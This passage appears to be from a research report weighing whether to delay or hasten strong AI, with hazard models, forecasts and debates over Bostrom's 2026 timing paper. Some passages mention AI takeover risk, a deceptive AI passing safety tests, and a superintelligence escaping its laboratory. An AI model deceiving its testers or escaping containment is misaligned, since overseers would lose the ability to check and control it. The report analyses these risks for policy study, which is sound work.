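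Secrecy over graphite therefore probably made less difference than Weart thought. The episode supports the view that a technology will eventually arrive, because teams in Paris and New York found the neutrons within weeks of each other. It also shows how much decisions and materials can affect when it arrives and who builds it. The American government gave graphite the highest priority in war production and had a bomb by 1945. The German army decided that reactors would not settle the war soon enough and handed the work to a civilian ministry, and Germany never got a reactor to work during the war.

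### Technologies that people held back

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued that past restraint with other technologies shows that people can choose not to build AGI, but admitted that the precedents are imperfect. How relevant they are to AGI depends on what held each technology back.

Human cloning has been possible in principle since 1996, when Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 1998 European countries began signing a treaty against cloning people, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody is known to have cloned a baby there or anywhere else. The method is also dangerous. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar technique, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers, and only two babies survived.

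Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning could take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, because the clones would have to grow up first. A generation of restraint on human cloning is therefore weak evidence that people would hold back from a technology with immediate benefits. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban on strong AI would last for centuries. But the restraint on cloning has lasted for the 30 years since Dolly the sheep was born, and people who want time for alignment research would welcome a delay that long.

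A related case shows how a ban can fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A court sent him to prison for three years, and the practice did not spread. One breach did limited harm because each edited child requires a pregnancy, but someone who broke a ban on strong AI could make thousands of copies of the system in a day.

Supersonic airliners failed for more ordinary reasons. Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, after objections to its cost and noise, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of sonic booms. Concorde, built by Britain and France, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it used a great deal of fuel and only 14 entered airline service. No airliner has carried passengers faster than sound since. Air forces, however, flew supersonic jets throughout.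 This fits the Mechanize argument well, because people kept using supersonic flight to help win wars even after they gave it up as a way to save wealthy travellers a few hours.

Nuclear weapons fit the claim of inevitability less well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, although many others could build them. Treaties, inspections, allies' promises of protection and the difficulty of making bomb fuel helped slow their spread. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. So countries have held back for decades, even where the military advantage was enormous. But nobody stopped the first country from building the bomb, and the first strong AI system may be the one that matters most.

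These cases make long delays believable, especially for a technology like advanced AI that needs rare materials or large factories, though none of them shows that humanity could forgo strong AI forever. Governments have already begun to intervene. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the United States made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### Would a delay make progress more sudden?

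Some people accept that a pause is possible but think it would backfire. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. If training stopped while chips kept improving, unused computing power, called an overhang, would build up, and developers could use it all at once when the pause ended. AI might then jump past the intermediate stages at which people could have noticed problems and fixed them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that building strong AI sooner could make the transition more gradual, because the overhang would be smaller.

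The size of the jump after a pause depends on what continues during it. Suppose the largest training runs had been using four times as much computing power each year, partly because chips provided 1.4 times as much computing power for the same money each year and partly because companies spent more. After a five-year pause in which only the chips improved, the old budget would buy 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as much computing power. At the earlier pace, developers would have made that jump in about 15 months, so they would still be nearly four years behind where they would have been without the pause.

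If companies kept buying chips at the old rate to run their existing models, then switched them all to training on the day the pause ended, training compute could jump by a factor of up to 4⁵, or about a thousand. A jump that large would cancel the whole delay in computing power. This is the most worrying case, but even here strong AI would not arrive earlier than it would have without the pause.

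The argument also assumes computing power is the main thing holding AI back. If developers also need new ideas and practical experience, a pause would slow their progress on those too, since researchers learn how to train a large model partly by training smaller ones. The argument further assumes developers would take one huge step when they resumed, despite the risk of wasting a fortune on a failed training run.

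The fear has some historical support. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two graphics chips designed for video games. It made far fewer errors than its rivals, and much of the field soon adopted the same approach. Another industry had already paid for the computing power, so AI researchers only had to use it. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it two years later. This lag suggests that developers use new capacity quickly and would probably use a stockpile quickly too, but it also suggests that AI had little overhang at the time.

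Progress in other fields has resumed after a long halt without a sudden leap. The Empire State Building was the world's tallest building for almost 40 years while engineering improved, and the tower that overtook it in 1970 was only 9% taller. The comparison is loose, since a company can rent more chips far more easily than it can add floors to a skyscraper. Still, it shows that people don't always use stored-up potential all at once.

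Gamers paid for the chips behind AlexNet in 2012, but AI companies now pay for much of the progress in advanced chips, so a long pause in training would probably slow that progress too. A pause could also limit the number of chips that companies install, and it could end gradually, with a cap on training runs that rises a little each year. Building AI faster attracts more money into chip factories. In early 2024, a year after Altman warned about overhang, newspapers reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's supply of chips.

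## How do the dangers of waiting compare with the dangers of going early?

Each year spent waiting for strong AI carries some background hazard, the chance of a permanent loss from causes that strong AI would remove, and this danger adds up over time. Waiting also gives researchers more time to lower the launch risk. The best launch date depends on how fast the background danger accumulates and how fast the launch risk falls, if it falls at all.

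### Three numbers

Let h be the background hazard per year and p₀ the launch risk if people deployed strong AI today. Let s be the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which research lowers the launch risk each year. (Earlier, s stood for the yearly chance of stagnation.) For a good outcome, humanity first has to get through t years of waiting without a permanent loss, which has a probability of e^(−ht). Then the launch has to go well. After t years of research the launch risk has fallen to p₀e^(−st), so the chance of a good outcome is

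e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))

To find the best date, consider one more year of waiting. If the launch risk has reached p, another year of research lowers it by about s × p. Another year of background hazard costs about h × (1 − p), because a disaster during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile until the cost catches up with the benefit, which happens when

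p = h / (h + s)

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and research lowers it by 5% a year, to about 19% next year. The 20% and 5% are illustrations, since nobody has measured either. Launching today would give an 80% chance of a good outcome, and the table shows what waiting could add. The hazards of 0.011% and 0.31% are the middle and high estimates of permanent loss given earlier.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of a good outcome |
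|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 90 years | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.31% | 25 years | 5.8% | 87.2% |
| 1% | Under 4 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 1.25% or more | None | 20% | 80% or less |

Immediate launch is therefore best only if the background hazard is above 1.25% a year. If safety progress is only 1% a year, the threshold falls to 0.25%. Below that threshold, slower progress can lengthen the best wait. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait grows from 46 years to 79, but the chance of a good outcome reaches only 84%. If research did not improve safety, any wait would only reduce the chance of a good outcome.

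Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With h at 0.1% and s back at 5%, a ten-year wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 87%, and a twenty-year wait raises it to 91%. The chance peaks at 46 years and then falls slowly, to 90% after a century. Waiting half a century too long would therefore do far less harm than not waiting at all.

The launch risk at which to stop waiting doesn't depend on today's launch risk, p₀. If a discovery halved the risk overnight, a careful planner would still wait until it fell to 2%, but the risk would reach that level 14 years sooner.

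Different planners may also use different values of h. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own yearly risk at 1%, even if the risk that humanity loses its knowledge for good is only 0.1%. It would then launch at a risk of almost 17%, and everyone else would share that risk.

### A thousand years of patience

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made a similar comparison with his own estimates. He put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%. He chose a value between Ord's 10% estimate for the century, which assumes a serious effort at safety, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible with no alignment work. He guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

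He compared this with what he called state risks, the dangers that accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters add up to about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the yearly benefit of alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese wrote, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much added risk.

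He concluded that people should hasten superintelligence only if the other risks exceeded about 1% a year. On his own numbers, the threshold should start at 2% a year when the launch risk is 50%, because half of the futures that a background disaster destroyed would have ended badly anyway. The threshold falls towards 1% as AI becomes safer.

However, state risks are the smaller part of the background hazard. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together these are about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a century, these non-AI risks amount to just under 0.09% a year, so the 0.1% row of the table fairly represents his estimates.

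McAleese treated most of this as step risk, danger that comes with a particular transition, such as the first time anyone can build a deadly virus at home. Step risks are a better argument for haste than asteroids, because if superintelligence comes first rather than last, humanity has to survive only one dangerous transition without its help instead of all of them.

McAleese pointed out that speeding up superintelligence so that it arrives first leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. People could achieve the same order by delaying the other technologies instead. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. Controls on the most dangerous virus research, along with better vaccines, would reduce h without adding to the launch risk. These measures would need a lot of international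 cooperation, but so would most ways of managing superintelligence.

The guess of one percentage point a year is the weakest of McAleese's numbers, and he called it very uncertain. The rate may fall as easy discoveries run out, or rise as more researchers join. He also expected alignment work to become more useful as superintelligence approached, because researchers would know what kind of system they were aligning. If so, a year of delay just before launch is worth more than a year of delay decades earlier.

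### What the model leaves out

Research may not remove all the launch risk. If 10 of the 20 percentage points remain no matter how long people work, the best wait at a hazard of 0.1% falls from 46 years to 35, and the chance of a good outcome peaks at 85%. Launching immediately becomes the best choice at a hazard of 0.63% instead of 1.25%.

Launch risk could even rise during a delay. As chips get cheaper, more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, and McAleese expected the poorer ones to have little money for safety teams. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a home computer. Safety would then decline over time unless somebody also controlled the chips, and waiting would make both dangers worse.

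The background hazard may change too. If AI systems well short of strong AI helped terrorists make pathogens, h would grow each year. That would make a long wait more dangerous, but part of the extra danger would come from developing AI quickly.

The model also assumes that a successful launch ends all danger at once. If strong AI would remove only half of the background hazard, only that half counts towards h, since the rest continues whether people launch or not. The catastrophic setbacks MacAskill describes could follow a successful launch, so they weaken the case for haste in the same way. The model leaves out deaths from disease or old age during the wait, which Bostrom's 2026 timing models include.

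### Growing out of danger

A very different model suggests that slowing down is usually a mistake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assumed that the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is. A world with nuclear weapons but poor diplomacy might be dangerous, while a later one with rapid vaccines and better safeguards might be safe. If δ(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, the total danger is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

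X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA

The chance of escaping catastrophe is e^(−X). Faster progress lowers X by shortening the time spent at each level. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. So in this model, general acceleration either helps or makes no difference.

Permanent stagnation is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually proves fatal if it never ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined a shock that sent the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and if this kept happening, something would eventually go fatally wrong.

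Why should the hazard ever fall? Their answer is that people buy more safety as they get richer. In the model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and δ̄, α and β are constants. A poor society keeps everything and accepts the danger. In a rich one, another holiday matters less and staying alive matters more, so people give up a growing share. The hazard rises at first and later falls. Economists call such a path a Kuznets curve, and they have described pollution in the same way.

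In the paper's simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden jump that put technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small benefit for ten years. It would disappear if the jump came from building strong AI early and this raised the launch risk by just 1.1 percentage points. In the earlier example, ten years of safety progress lowered the launch risk by almost eight points.

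The result also requires every technology that affects the danger to speed up together, a condition AI may not meet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, dividing the danger by (1 + t)² at time t. If risky technology grows like the square root of (1 + t), the total danger is finite and humanity may survive. If someone speeds it up to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain. A company that hastens AI's abilities without hastening alignment is doing something similar.

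The danger must also come mainly from having a technology, because speed may not help if the danger comes from introducing one. Ten risky experiments might be just as dangerous in one year as spread over ten, in which case faster progress makes no difference. If doing them all at once is more dangerous than doing them in turn, faster progress makes things worse. The launch of strong AI is this kind of risk.

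Good policy can reduce this problem if one precaution covers many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases, for example, protects people from every laboratory in the city. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that protective equipment doesn't have this advantage when each laboratory has to buy its own.

People also have to care enough about safety as they grow richer. In the model this depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough, and faster growth may bring the catastrophe forward. The paper uses 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. Governments must also respond sensibly to the danger, but the paper cites Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal.

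In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces danger largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They did not oppose heavy regulation, and they favoured well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. A pause in the largest AI training runs might fit that description today. It would fit less well if AI were doing most of the world's research, because pausing AI would then slow nearly everything.

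### How many years could haste save?

Hastening strong AI can save only the years before it would have arrived anyway, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is among the later ones. The survey polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

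The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

There are signs that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies had overestimated it slightly.

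In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gave much shorter forecasts. Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027. Part of his evidence came from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had a year before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

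The same finding changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

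Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could improve themselves enormously with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough for much confidence that they could, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

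Such forecasts can change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Comparing several dates is therefore safer than relying on one. The table gives the total background risk between now and the end of each year. Haste could remove at most that total, and could remove all of it only if strong AI arrived tomorrow.

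| If strong AI would otherwise arrive in | h = 0.011% | h = 0.1% | h = 0.31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (roughly Lifland and colleagues) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 2030 (Patel) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 2040 (Erdil) | 0.15% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 2050 (median expert) | 0.26% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

### How dangerous would a launch be?

Most estimates of launch risk are larger than anything in that table, although few of them describe exactly the same event. McAleese cited a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average chance of 18% that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a later survey in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070.

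The threshold for an immediate launch depends heavily on the launch risk. With safety progress at 5% a year, a launch risk of 5% makes immediate launch best if the background hazard is above 0.26%, slightly below the high estimate of 0.31%. A launch risk of 38% raises the threshold to about 3%. Someone who thinks the launch risk is low and the background hazard is high can therefore favour haste without making an arithmetic mistake.

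Paul Christiano is worried about AI in particular. He runs the Alignment Research Center, formerly headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he spoke as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and thought it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers pressed on at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

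Dividing the total risk of takeover by the chance that superintelligence arrives gives the launch risk, which is the risk of takeover if superintelligence does arrive. If the total risk is above 10% and the chance of arrival is one in three, the launch risk is above 30%. This is a rough estimate, since an AI might take over without being superintelligent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised his view more starkly, as a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can.

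One person's judgement is weak evidence for an exact figure, even from someone who has spent years on the problem. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to change which risk is larger. A yearly takeover risk of 1% would still be ten times a background hazard of 0.1%.

Christiano's proposal also shows how short a useful delay could be. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He reasoned that if a laboratory later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He said that better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view.

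If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a twelve-month delay adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of takeover from, say, 10% to 9.8%.

### Does safety work keep up?

A delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer, so s matters as much as the launch risk, but nobody has a good measurement of s. Christiano thinks that better training and grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies are not on track to align even an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

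These judgements are about whether alignment will be ready in time, not whether it is advancing. Research could lower the launch risk by 5% every year and still be far from finished when strong AI arrived. METR's finding makes this more likely, because if AI progress has doubled in speed and alignment research has not sped up, each step in ability now comes with half as much safety work as before.

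AI could also speed up alignment research. Patel argued that current systems are especially good at well-defined problems, and that much AI research consists of such problems because developers can test whether a new method makes a model more capable. Some alignment work is also well defined and testable, but researchers can't easily use today's models to test whether a much more intelligent system would still obey people once it could refuse. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

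If AI turned out to be excellent at safety research, the case for a pause just before launch would get stronger. Suppose AI assistants raised safety progress to 50% a year. With a launch risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1%, a one-year delay would lower that launch risk to about 12%. The best wait would be nine years instead of 46, and the chance of a good outcome would reach 99%.

Advocates of haste object that researchers can't study a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so holding back development might also hold back safety. If safety progress, s, were close to zero until strong AI was nearly ready, an early delay would achieve little. With a launch risk of 20% and a hazard of 0.1%, haste is right if s is below 0.4% a year. This is a good argument against stopping decades too soon. It is weaker once developers have powerful models, because researchers can study those models while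 developers postpone the next ones.

### Two years sooner

Suppose that strong AI would arrive at the end of 2030 and that a great effort could bring it forward to the end of 2028. The effort would avoid two years of background hazard, or about 0.2 percentage points at h = 0.1%, but it would also lose two years of safety progress. In the worked example, the launch risk would be 18.1% in 2028, against 16.4% in 2030, and the overall chance of a good outcome would fall from 83.3% to 81.7%.

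So haste adds about 1.6 percentage points of risk in this case, after subtracting the danger it avoids. Haste would make up for the lost research only if the background hazard were above 1% a year, more than three times the high estimate of permanent loss. At the middle estimate of 0.011%, two years of haste would avoid a risk of about 1 in 4,500.

People who expect a long wait have a better reply. If strong AI would otherwise arrive after the best date, then in the model, hastening it improves the odds of a good outcome. Suppose a special effort would bring it forward from 2100 to 2050. By 2050, safety research would already have lowered the launch risk from 20% to 6%, and another 50 years would remove only 5.5 points more. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of a good outcome is about 92% for either date. At 0.31%, it is 87% for 2050 and 79% for 2100.

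This was closer to how things looked in 2009, when people could reasonably believe that strong AI was a century away. The same reasoning gives little reason to hurry when forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, because the best date in the worked example is later than that. It is 2072 at a hazard of 0.1%, and 2051 even at the high estimate.

Macías, who thought nuclear weapons had already put humanity in acute danger, might reply that the hazard is much higher than any of these estimates. But a hazard of 1.25% a year, enough to justify immediate launch in the example, means a 46% chance of permanent loss within 50 years. A high risk of nuclear war alone wouldn't make the hazard that high, because most of those wars would also have to leave survivors who never recovered.

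McAleese warned that war, or even worsening relations between great powers, could make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to develop AI recklessly. The events that raise h would then raise the launch risk too. If the danger came from a crisis lasting a few years, strong AI would also have to arrive before the crisis passed to help.

When the hazard is high, reducing it directly does far more good than choosing the right launch date. If the hazard is 1% a year, waiting for the best moment instead of launching today raises the chance of a good outcome by less than half a percentage point. Halving the hazard, through arms control or better defences against pandemics, would raise that chance by about four points.

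## Do the lives that delay would cost justify speed?

So far, this report has considered only one harm from waiting, the risk of a disaster from which humanity never recovers. But about 170,000 people die every day, some 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. An aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so each year of delay could mean tens of millions more deaths.

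In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses these deaths to argue for speed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them a little later. Bostrom thinks it is misleading to liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as other writers do, because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas people would still die without superintelligence.

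### Counting only people alive now

In 2003 Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth millions of years of delay. The new paper differs mainly in taking a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people matter. Its argument therefore doesn't depend on saving knowledge for future generations.

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a person-affecting view. If you leave a stranger to drown, the stranger has a complaint against you, but if you decline to create a happy person, nobody does. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes the best-known difficulty, the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. The first child can't complain, since the alternative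 was never to exist, so a simple person-affecting view permits the worse choice. Many people find that hard to believe, though a growing number of philosophers accept it and others have devised versions of the view that avoid it.

Replying to critics on LessWrong, Bostrom called the person-affecting view one possible component of a more complicated morality. He doesn't claim that the view is correct, but he thought it useful to work out what each component implies on its own.

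### The 97% limit

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced that rate forever would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

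(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as pleasant, the limit would rise to about 67%.

A higher life expectancy doesn't make a gamble acceptable. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A commenter pointed out that the formula would then justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out fairness and much else, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

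### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A patient may do better to postpone the operation until surgeons have improved. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one, while research reduces the launch risk at a rate k. Waiting pays until the launch risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This rule is nearly the same as the one for humanity as a whole, p = h / (h + s), but with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard. An average of 40 years left gives a death rate of 2.5% a year, 25 times a background hazard of 0.1%. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait in the model is 46 years for humanity as a whole but zero for people alive today. Binder (2021) had already warned in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish actors who value their own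 survival should accept riskier gambles.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if research lowers the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Launch risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
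| Future years count 3% less per year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years weakens the case for haste because most of the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are far away. At 3% a year, they are worth only about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years expected without a launch are worth 18. The highest risk of death at which an immediate launch is still justified falls from 97% to 44%.

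The last row accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so a thousand extra years may not be worth a hundred times as much as ten. Even with this adjustment, the optimal launch times in the model carry large risks. In the 50% column, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

The optimal delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, as in the model for humanity as a whole. With a launch risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the optimal delay is zero without discounting and 29 years with it.

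All these waits are probably too short, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time. About 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, a rate of 0.8% rather than the model's 2.5%, though the rate among people now alive will rise as they age. At 0.8%, with 5% annual safety progress, the rule means waiting until the launch risk falls to about 13%. Someone who started at 20% would wait several years instead of launching immediately.

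### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The timing model treats all research time as equally useful, but Bostrom, like McAleese, expects late research to achieve more. He thinks progress will be fastest once developers have built strong AI but not yet deployed it, partly because the system could help. As an illustration, he supposes that the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. At these rates, a 16-month pause would cut the risk by nearly half, while the next five years would remove less than a quarter of what was left.

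Suppose that strong AI is five years away, the launch risk is 20% now, and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. In the model, the best choice is to pause for about nine months once the system exists and launch at a risk of about 9%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best choice would be to do so and then pause for 16 months. The risk at launch would be slightly higher, about 10%, but the benefits would arrive more than four years earlier. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build the system and then pause briefly before deploying it.

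The advice to hurry depends on the assumed size of that burst of safety progress. If finished systems proved no easier to make safe than their predecessors, developers who hurried would have given up five years of research for nothing. The advice also depends on the system being harmless while developers study it, but a superintelligence that could escape its laboratory would be dangerous before anyone deployed it.

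Another version of the model adds safety tests. Nobody knows the true risk at first, so people launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. One example uses the same five-year scenario, but with seven possible risk levels, from 1% to 99%, that are equally likely when the system is first built. In that example, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average launch risk from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, tests shorten the pause.

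But the test results have to be trustworthy. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argued that current testing is close to circular. Testers want to find out whether an AI is dangerous, but their results mean little unless the AI is neither able nor inclined to deceive them. A deceptive system could pass repeated tests, and people following the policy would then launch it sooner.

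### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, but if hastening AI ends in catastrophe, it also kills everybody who refused the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families.

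Häggström compared AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, except that the driver asks the passengers first and the companies don't. He accepted that medical consent doesn't carry over neatly to large projects, because giving each person a veto would prohibit almost any technology that affects many people. He called instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later essay about Bostrom's paper, he asked for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

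Consent matters even more because the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, ill or poor should usually want it sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for safety research. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would therefore bring the date forward. The young would then bear a risk mainly for the benefit of others, which is another reason to seek their consent.

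The AI researcher Jan Kulveit complained in the comments on the paper that it lets a utilitarian planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the options. He also expected that the actual decision process would not be fully legitimate, so people may want to know which way to push. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle any company to act on the result.

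Any consent would also have to cover more than one release. Häggström discussed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Children and the rest of history

Kulveit also complained that the paper leaves out things most people want besides a long life, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for other living people has little overall effect, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

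The LessWrong user habryka objected more strongly, comparing the paper's standpoint to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. He also argued that if earlier generations had followed the same advice, they would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom answered that governments already act more as if they served their living citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for today's voters. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But habryka pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is happy.

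Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Those people would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%.

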